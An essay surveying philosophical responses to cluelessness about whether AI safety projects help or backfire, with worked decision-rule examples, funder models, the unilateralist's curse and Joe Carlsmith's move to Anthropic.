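Extinction is a good counterexample to the claim that all effects fade, since it is permanent. But preventing extinction may not have a lasting effect, because something else could kill everyone later. If the risk of extinction is r in each later century, humanity can expect to last about 1/r more centuries. At 1% per century, that is 100 centuries, or a trillion lives if there are ten billion in each. At 10%, it is 10 centuries and 100 billion lives. The long-run case for preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore strongest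 for people who expect the world to be fairly safe afterwards.

Persistence also doesn't show which actions make extinction less likely. Kollin and colleagues accept that people may know the value of a lock-in event, but deny that people know how their actions affect its probability. If a safety project backfires, persistence makes the harm last too. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

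### Thornley's coin toss

Elliott Thornley won first prize in the competition by arguing that people can rule out some actions even if they accept all of DiGiovanni's premises. Suppose someone knows so little about a claim that any probability from below 1% to above 99% is reasonable. They can choose an action that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, one that saves 100 lives if it is false, or one that saves one life for certain. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by each action, and by a fourth option of tossing a coin to choose between the first two.

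| Choice | If the claim is 0.5% likely | If it is 50% likely | If it is 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that the claim is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Bet that it is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one life for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under the maximality rule, neither bet is better than saving one life, because each does worse at one end of the probability range. But saving one life is not the best choice at any probability, and Thornley thinks it would plainly be wrong to choose it. The coin toss supports the same conclusion without relying on that intuition. It saves 50 lives in expectation at every probability, so even the maximality rule ranks it above saving one life. DiGiovanni's conclusion that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds is therefore false in this case.

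In general, under standard mathematical assumptions, if an action isn't the best under any reasonable distribution, some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them. Thornley recommends instead choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one reasonable distribution. The easiest way to find such an action is to write down the probabilities one would give if forced to, then maximise expected value, which is almost a return to acting on a best guess.

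Identifying the actions to avoid is harder. Thornley's example of such an action is giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, since no amount of reflection would show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. Commenters objected that this test excludes nearly any donation to any charity, and that $5 could be just as good as the other two amounts. Thornley replied that extreme choices, such as giving away all one's money, can still pass the test.

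According to Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton's main objection is that being best under one distribution is very weak support for an action. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one reasonable distribution but terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause is better. Thornley's rule permits both staying and leaving.

The possibility of backfire weakens the argument further. A losing bet in Thornley's example does no harm. If it killed 100 people, the coin toss would save nobody in expectation, and saving one life would be the best choice when the claim is very close to 50% likely. The rule would then permit the safe option along with both bets. A funder whose AI projects might do as much harm as good faces this second kind of bet, so Thornley's argument gives them little reason to take the gamble.

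### Degrees of justification

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) that the maximality rule lets any single reasonable distribution prevent one action from being ranked above another. Suppose the expected effect of an action ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to sparing a group of people a lifetime of it, depending on the distribution. The rule doesn't rank this action above doing nothing, because its expected effect is slightly negative at one end of the range.

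Vinding would instead let one action be better than another to some degree. If an action's expected value ranges from a negative low to a positive high, one simple measure of how much better it is than doing nothing is

(high + low) / (high − low)

which lies between −1 and 1. A project whose expected value ranges from −0.10 to +0.20 scores 0.33. A bonus of 0.01, which made no difference under the maximality rule, raises the score to 0.40. A gift of bed nets with an immediate benefit of 1 and later effects anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 scores only 0.001.

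People should then bet on the best-supported strategies, in proportion to how strong that support is. Vinding's main candidates are doing research to improve these estimates and building up money and skilled people for better-informed altruists to draw on later. Vinding also suggests, more tentatively, making future AI systems reliably cooperative.

Mogensen thought the criticism of maximality deserved to be taken seriously, but wasn't sure how to understand the alternative, because whether to prefer one action to another seems to be a yes-or-no question. Clifton objected that if actions are ranked by the midpoint of each one's range, the ranking can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose action A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and action B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range has the higher midpoint. If an unrelated event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 is added to both, B's range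 has the higher midpoint, although the difference between the two actions is unchanged under every distribution. Vinding replied that the event does change what people should expect overall, and that the measure is only one example of a graded approach.

DiGiovanni worries that people can't say whether the high end of the range is further from zero than the low end, and his own case study of a safety programme illustrates this. The totals for two different values of a future under benevolent humans were +0.0058 and −0.0122. These give a score of −0.36, so Vinding's measure would count against the programme. Raising the less favourable value from 0.2 to 1.0 changes the low total to −0.0042 and the score to +0.16. A graded rule can therefore give people a reason for or against reducing AI risk, and here the answer depends on a wild guess.

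### Learning under cluelessness

If nobody can compare the total consequences of any two actions, nobody can show that research into those consequences is worthwhile either. Many people will see this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. When no long-term project is clearly better than the best short-term one, the natural response is to fund research that might find one. Greaves and MacAskill suggest this in a passage that *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"* discusses. DiGiovanni accepts the uncomfortable implication that nobody can show such research is worthwhile, because efforts to learn more or build up resources also have large side effects, as safety research does if it speeds up capabilities.

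*The Learning Trap* (Pandori, 2026) uses simulations to argue that cluelessness persists partly because people respond to it by doing nothing. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, while Pandori chose the line of argument and reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent chose among ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth nothing. It got rough feedback on whatever it tried. Over 500 rounds, an agent with precise probabilities gained about 661 units on average. An agent with imprecise probabilities that picked at random among the options it couldn't rank gained about 670. A third agent took the safe option unless a project was better under every distribution. In 300 runs it never tried a project, so it learned nothing and gained nothing. In a second simulation without feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

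The third model offers a choice between a familiar activity, worth 1 unit per period, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar activity is worth 2 units per period if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, the agent loses 50 units once and goes back to the familiar one. Over T periods, trying it has the higher expected value if the chance of a good result is above

51 / (T + 51).

This threshold is 34% for 100 periods and 9% for 500. Someone who considers any chance from 15% to 90% reasonable should therefore try the new activity if they have 500 periods, even under the maximality rule.

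DiGiovanni replied that he had never told people to default to inaction. He also pointed out that nobody knows how many periods there will be, and if there are only 100, the same range of probabilities gives no verdict. In the model, one attempt reveals everything that matters, but real experience may reveal a few new considerations and leave others undiscovered that would reverse the verdict.

The model also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, but people couldn't recover from an AI catastrophe. If a bad result left the agent with nothing for all T periods, the chance of a good result would have to exceed 50%, however long the horizon. The essay makes a good case for research whose failures are survivable, but it doesn't justify experiments that could cause a catastrophe.

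### Bracketing

When total consequences may be impossible to compare, bracketing bases the choice on those that people can compare. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified version of Mogensen's two charities. Bed nets are worth 10 units to one child, and a wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for bed nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither is better. If the donor sets future generations aside, the nets are better, by 10 units to 1.

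The theory has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, and favors an option if it is better for all of those groups. The next example is from the paper, and my only change is to name the people. In it, any probability that the claim is true is reasonable.

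| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the claim is true | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if the claim is false | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the claim is true | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if the claim is false | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ann does better with A whatever happens. Which option is better for Ben or for Cal depends on the probability of the claim, so someone using bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and chooses A. But B has the larger total whether the claim is true or false. Choosing A therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its results are better in every possible state. Top-down bracketing leads to B, because the comparison is clear for all three people taken together. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

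Both versions can rank options in a circle. Suppose Dee gets 2 units from option X, 1 from Y and 0 from Z. Ed gets 2, 20 and 10 from the same options if a claim is true, and 10, 2 and 20 if it is false. It is unclear whether X or Y is better for Ed, so both versions rank them by what Dee gets, and X beats Y. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because Ed gains more from Z than Dee loses whether or not the claim is true.

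Someone with circular rankings might accept a series of trades that leaves them with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by discarding any plan that at some point requires a choice with clearly worse total consequences, then having people compare the remaining plans as wholes. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, partly because it may not always support gathering useful information.

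Proponents of bracketing argue that it favours near-term causes, because people are generally more clueless about distant effects. This doesn't rule out work on AI risk, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive today. But bracketing sets those people aside if it is unclear whether a project makes them safer. If success and failure would have equal and opposite effects on them, bracketing doesn't support a project whose chance of success is somewhere between 45% and 60%, but it does support one whose chance is somewhere between 55% and 70%.

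### The case for starting with individuals

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that moral reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint if someone chooses B, but neither Ben nor Cal has a clear complaint if someone chooses A. The paper concludes that a larger total shouldn't override Ann's interests, and that altruists don't always have to follow statewise dominance.

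Mogensen replied that the result depends on how one identifies people. Whoever would get 20 units under B, whether Ben or Cal, is certain to be worse off under A. If that description picks out a person whose interests count, then someone has a clear complaint about A.

The problem is worse for AI risk, because most future people will exist only if certain things happen. Clifton imagines Alice, who will have a happy life in one possible future and won't exist otherwise. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice has a clear interest in that future, and so does everyone else who would live in it. The calculation must then include their interests again, and with them the uncertainty about which actions make that future more likely. Impartial Partially answered that when one person's interests favour an action, another's oppose it and the balance is unclear, either choice really is permissible.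 DiGiovanni said the essay had made him view bottom-up bracketing more favourably, but he still doubts that the best-justified versions of the theory will give much practical guidance.

### Two AI projects under the different rules

These replies can lead to different conclusions about the same project. In an invented example, a monitoring project would benefit people alive today by 1 to 3 units, and its later effects would range from −1,000 to +800. A research project's effects would range from −1 to +3 on people alive today and from −800 to +1,000 later. The table compares each project with doing nothing, with the middle of its total range as the best guess.

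| Rule | Monitoring project | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No verdict | No verdict |
| Best guess | Reject (−98) | Fund (+101) |
| Thornley's rule | Either choice is permissible | Either choice is permissible |
| Vinding's measure | Reject (−0.11) | Fund (+0.11) |
| Bracketing | Fund | No verdict |

Only the best guess and Vinding's measure can restore a reason to reduce AI risk for the sake of the distant future, and both depend on estimates DiGiovanni considers arbitrary. Thornley's rule gives people a reason to avoid actions that are never the best, but it doesn't favour safety work over doing nothing in either case. Bracketing gives people a reason to help those they clearly can, but that reason could equally support handing out bed nets instead of working on AI safety.

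Suppose a project had the monitoring project's effects on people alive today and the research project's later effects. It would rank first under the best guess, Vinding's measure and bracketing, and Thornley's rule would permit it. A funder who can't estimate the distant future at all could still look for the near-term benefit by asking whether a project clearly makes people safer over the next few decades.

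## How funders and researchers decide when the direction is uncertain

Funders have to accept or reject projects, and researchers have to choose jobs, while philosophers still disagree about cluelessness. Most funders and researchers estimate what they can and then take some precautions against doing harm.

### Cost-effectiveness models that include backfire

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, released a cost-effectiveness model in 2023 in which an effort to prevent human extinction can accidentally cause it. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, such as how long humanity would survive after the next few decades. In each run, the program draws a value from every range and randomly selects whether the project helps, does nothing or does harm. It then averages the results of 150,000 runs.

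By default, the model gave a very large project on AI misalignment a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project did have an effect, it had a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm, and the harm was 30% as large as the benefit would have been. That makes a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of doing harm. As a share of the full benefit, the expected value is

1.89% − 0.3 × 0.81% = 1.65%.

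The project would break even if only 23% of its effects were good, well below the estimated 70%. But that margin depends on the size of the harm, which nobody has data on. If the harm equals the benefit, the expected value falls to 1.08%, and if it is more than about 2.3 times the benefit, the project does more harm than good on average. One reader asked why the very large project was more likely than a small one to do nothing, when a bigger project should have more chance of both helping and backfiring.

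When Rethink Priorities modeled projects with very long-run effects, the average result kept switching between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settled only after billions of simulations. An invented example shows why. If one simulation in 100,000 prevents an extinction and one in 200,000 causes one, a run of 150,000 simulations will contain about two such events on average. In roughly a fifth of such runs, the extinctions caused will outnumber those prevented, even though the project is twice as likely to prevent an extinction as to cause one.

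The model draws each input independently, but a project might be more likely to backfire in the futures with the most to lose. Running more simulations doesn't correct for leaving out that connection. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures, one worth 1 and the other worth 1,000. A project that helps 95% of the time in the small future and 45% of the time in the large one helps 70% of the time overall. But if success saves the whole value of the future and failure destroys as much, the project's expected value is about −50. Rethink Priorities warns that a similar link between backfire and the speed of space settlement could make the expected value of this work massively negative.

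### Aversion to making things worse

Some funders would turn down a project with positive expected value because it might do harm. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* calls this difference-making risk aversion, a term that also covers a dislike of achieving nothing. The report distinguishes it from wanting to avoid the worst states of the world and from ambiguity aversion, which is extra caution when the probabilities are unclear.

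The table shows how much these attitudes matter. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of value per $1,000, a score of 1 means at least ten, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Both existential risk projects are models rather than real charities, and their effects last for 10,000 to 100,000 years. The cautious project has a smaller expected benefit but is more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire.

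| Project | Expected value only | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to the worst states of the world | Averse to the worst states and to unclear probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Cautious existential risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A general preference for caution doesn't settle whether to fund AI safety, because someone who mainly fears catastrophe has a reason to fund even a project that might backfire, while someone who mainly fears causing a catastrophe has a reason not to fund it.

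Even mild risk aversion can change a funding decision. Someone who cares only about expected value will give up saving ten people for certain if they have more than a 1% chance of saving 1,000. According to the report, someone who would require a 3% chance should not fund any of the existential risk projects it considered.

The same attitude can be applied to the AI misalignment project, for example by raising the probability of doing at least as well as each result to the power 1.31, which makes a 3% chance count as 1%. The 1.89% chance of helping then counts as 0.55%, while the 0.81% chance of doing harm counts as 1.06%. If the harm is 30% as large as the benefit, the project is still slightly better than doing nothing. If they are equally large, it is worse, even though its expected value is positive.

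The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas have argued that this kind of risk aversion can conflict with wanting the world to be better. For example, suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and an action would make it worth 0 after heads and 11 after tails. The action replaces an even chance of 10 or 0 with an even chance of 11 or 0, which is plainly better. But it has a 50% chance of making the world worse by 10, so a person sufficiently afraid of doing harm will refuse to take it.

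If each project is slightly more likely to help than to harm, enough independent projects together have good odds of helping overall. The world loses that benefit if every funder rejects their own project for fear of doing harm. A funder can still reasonably refuse to impose large risks on people who haven't agreed to them, but that refusal rests on a moral rule about harming others, which needs a separate defence.

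### Value of information

A funder who doesn't know whether a project will help or harm can pay for a study first. Suppose the project gains 10 with a probability of 55% and loses 10 otherwise, so it is worth 1. A study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad, and the funder goes ahead only if the answer is favourable. There is a 44% chance that the project is good and the study approves it, and a 9% chance that the project is bad and the study approves it anyway. The expected value is now

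0.44 × 10 − 0.09 × 10 = 3.5.

The funder should therefore pay up to 2.5 for the study. Most of the gain comes from cancelling bad projects, since the chance of funding one falls from 45% to 9%.

If the study is right with probability a, the plan is worth 10a − 4.5. This is more than 1, the value of going ahead without the study, only if a is above 55%. A less accurate study is worthless because the funder would do better to ignore it.

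For AI safety, a study can usually observe only a proxy, such as a benchmark score or the number of people who watch a video. If the proxy moves in the same direction as the real effect 60% of the time, and the study gets the proxy's direction right 80% of the time, the study is right about the real effect only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Using the study then raises the plan's value from 1 to 1.1, a gain of 0.1. A study that measured the real effect directly with the same 80% accuracy would add 2.5.

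Researchers can compare malaria nets with vitamin supplements in trials, but a commenter on Kaleem's *Cost effectiveness of Longtermist interventions* (2024) argued that feedback on long-term work comes too late to compare projects this way. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model could estimate the value of research projects only in global health and animal welfare.

Some funders still make grants partly to learn from them. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Members of the fund's team first supported him at the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders were sceptical of such public communication. They wanted to learn whether it could work, and now consider the grant one of their better ones because the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people with accurate messages. This shows that the videos found an audience,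 but it is much harder to find out whether that audience then made AI safer, and a few viewers may even have decided to build AI themselves.

Studies are most useful for questions whose answers people can check within a few years. The answers rarely settle whether a project does more good than harm, but they could rule out a project whose main benefit turns out not to exist.

### The unilateralist's curse

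Even if every funder is careful, one funder's mistake may be enough for a harmful project to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want to do good, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than they should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

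An applicant rejected by one funder can apply to others. If five funders each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten funders, it is 89%.

One remedy is to require several approvals. The table assumes that each funder has an 80% chance of approving a good project.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
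|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 26% | 99% |
| Three | 6% | 94% |
| Four | 0.7% | 74% |
| Five | 0.03% | 33% |

Giving every funder a veto almost eliminates harmful projects, but it also stops two thirds of the good ones. If good and harmful projects are equally common and their effects are equally large, a veto does no better than letting any funder act alone, and requiring three approvals works best. If a harmful project's damage is ten times a good project's benefit, requiring four approvals works best.

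All of this depends on the funders making different mistakes. If they share advisers and assumptions and always reach the same verdict, a harmful project has a 20% chance of going ahead under every rule. A funder therefore learns more from someone with a different view of AI than from three close colleagues.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede history doesn't clearly support it. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform about as much as they should without meaning to. If so, consciously deferring to the group as well would stop too many good projects.

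The argument is most convincing for actions that anyone can take and nobody can undo. Either of the companies that found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026 could have published its methods without the other's agreement, and the other could not have made them secret again. The argument is much less convincing for a grant that a funder can stop after a year. Consultation is also less restrictive than a veto, because a funder who hears a good objection can change the project instead of cancelling it.

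### Keeping options open and building capacity

A researcher who delays publishing a dangerous result can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is out. That is a good reason to wait if more evidence is coming. Waiting also has a downside, since the result may be most useful now.

Karnofsky accepts in *Quotes* that companies and non-profits often try to preserve their options when they don't know what to do, but thinks this is a bad guide to policy. An organisation can decide not to use an option it keeps for itself, but it can't decide whether a government uses an option it has been given. If an abusive government would do twice as much harm with a power to halt AI development as a careful one would do good, creating that power is worthwhile only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that a careful government will hold it when it matters. Karnofsky notes that people have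 been keener to give governments power at some times than at others, which suggests that their confidence depends on who is in office.

Another way to prepare for later decisions is to train people and gather knowledge. Luke Muehlhauser wrote while at Open Philanthropy that whenever he investigated an AI project for its long-term effects, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he ended up almost entirely creating knowledge and training people who might later do useful work. He still funds work in this area. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists him as one of the managing directors of a fund that has made more than 570 grants.

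Training people delays the choice of project, but it doesn't avoid the risk of backfire. If 70 of a programme's 100 trainees go into safety, 20 leave the field and ten end up building more capable AI, the programme does good overall only if those ten do less than seven times as much harm per person as the 70 do good. A single graduate who founds a successful AI company, as several people worried about AI have done, could easily do more harm than all 70 do good. Knowledge can also spread to people with other aims.

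Muehlhauser's pessimism may apply less to narrow technical work. For example, research on preventing programming errors that reverse a system's goal, as one did at OpenAI in 2019, could avert something horrible, and it is hard to think of a way it could backfire on a similar scale. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's argument will reply that failing to think of one proves little. But a funder who has looked hard for a serious downside and found none is in a better position than one who already knows of several.

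### Spreading bets

A funder who supports many projects can also choose them so that some do well where others do badly. Suppose the main danger from AI is either loss of control or concentration of power, and nobody knows which. Strict regulation gains 4 if the danger is loss of control and loses 3 if it is concentration of power. Funding shared computing power for universities loses 2 if the danger is loss of control and gains 4 if it is concentration of power. Splitting the money equally between them gains 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Because the combination does good in both cases, it ranks above doing nothing even under the maximality rule, although neither project does alone.

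The calculation assumes that half the money buys half the effect and that the two projects don't interfere with each other. It also covers only two possibilities. If both projects would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, splitting the money between them does not protect against that.

Supporting many projects may not help much if one very bad grant can outweigh all the others. If 99 grants each do 1 unit of good and one does 150 units of harm, the net result is 51 units of harm. A funder in this position should spend more effort on screening out the worst projects than on slightly improving the average one.

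Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, has a different strategy, which he describes roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If AI advances quickly, his investments should gain value just when he thinks safety work needs more money. The danger is that the investments speed AI up. Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have raised the money from others anyway, but concedes that investing can signal approval. He has said that sign uncertainty comes up repeatedly in debates about the grants he funds.

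### Funders' published policies

According to *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, the ARM Fund launched in December 2023 and pays for technical research, policy work and training on AI risk. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many risky companies and hopes for a few large successes. But it notes that a failed company usually costs its investors only their money, whereas a bad grant can do active harm, so it tries to screen out projects with a high enough chance of serious harm. It is especially concerned about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe.

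One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. This gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because one enthusiast can't approve a project alone. But averaging can also hide a serious warning. Two scores of +5 and one of −2 average 2.67, which could be enough for approval even though one manager expects the project to do harm. Managers who read a colleague's assessment before scoring are also more likely to share that colleague's mistakes. Requiring further discussion after any negative score would address the averaging problem with little extra work.

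In May 2026, Rethink Priorities announced a fund that divides donations among other funds, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. Its model scores each fund under several worldviews, which are combinations of moral and factual beliefs. A worldview can give extra weight to avoiding harm and can include a cluelessness factor, which Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* defines as a number from 0 to 1 for each period of the future. A period's effects count in full at 1 and are ignored at 0, much as they might be under bracketing. If the best guess is that a project gains 2 over the next twenty years and loses 5 after that, it scores −3 when the later effects count in full and +2 when they are ignored. The project breaks even if the later effects have a factor of 0.4, and nobody has a good way to tell whether the right factor is 0.3 or 0.5.

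One of the risk profiles discounts the best 2.5% of simulated results because such extreme successes may not be believable. The AI misalignment project in the 2023 model had only a 1.89% chance of helping, so the discount would apply to all of its benefit and none of its harm. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 2.5% threshold is a judgement call.

The model also treats every fund as doing less good per dollar as it grows, but it doesn't distinguish between extra projects being less likely to succeed and being more likely to backfire. A fund might begin with projects that have a 60% chance of helping and, as it runs out of those, move on to ones with a 45% chance. If the projects that don't help do as much harm as the others do good, the later grants would be worse than nothing on average. The model also doesn't fully capture how one bad grant can damage other people's work. Rethink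 Priorities thinks this may matter most in AI policy, where many groups lobby the same officials.

Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions so that critics can change them and see how the results change. It also discloses that it has received grants from Longview and several other organisations connected to the funds it recommends.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

People choosing a job can't diversify as easily as funders can. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude, a decision he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose that risk, and that a wiser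 world wouldn't let Anthropic or its rivals try to build superintelligence with what they know now.

He nevertheless judges that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A leading AI company can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and set an example for the industry, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He weighs these benefits against its contribution to the race, to faster progress and to risky deployment. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like, and notes that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do. He is also wary of any argument that depends on the company making very large sacrifices for safety.

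Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends entirely on this judgement. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But joining can still be worthwhile if, for example, the employee's general help to the company does 2 units of harm and their own safety work does 3 units of good. Employees can easily overestimate the good their safety work does, because they see it much more clearly than their small contribution to the race.

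He considered several other ways the move could backfire. It would further concentrate safety researchers at one company, which he accepted as a real downside. It might also limit what he could say in public, so he agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there. If he could no longer write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He published his disagreements with the company partly so that people wouldn't mistake his joining for a full endorsement.

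Commenters argued that someone who helps decide how a model should behave shouldn't own shares that might lose value if the decision is bad for business. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for the time being, citing donations, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he might give the shares up later. An Anthropic employee said their own shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

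Carlsmith treated his job at Anthropic partly as an experiment to find out where he could be useful. He can leave if it goes badly, but he will learn much more there about whether he is good at the job than about whether Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely. Leaving may also become harder as he makes friends, gains influence and earns more shares. He said he would admit his mistake and go if he came to think he was wrong, but he didn't specify what evidence would persuade him. A few written conditions for leaving, agreed with a friend outside the company before he started, would have made that promise easier to keep.
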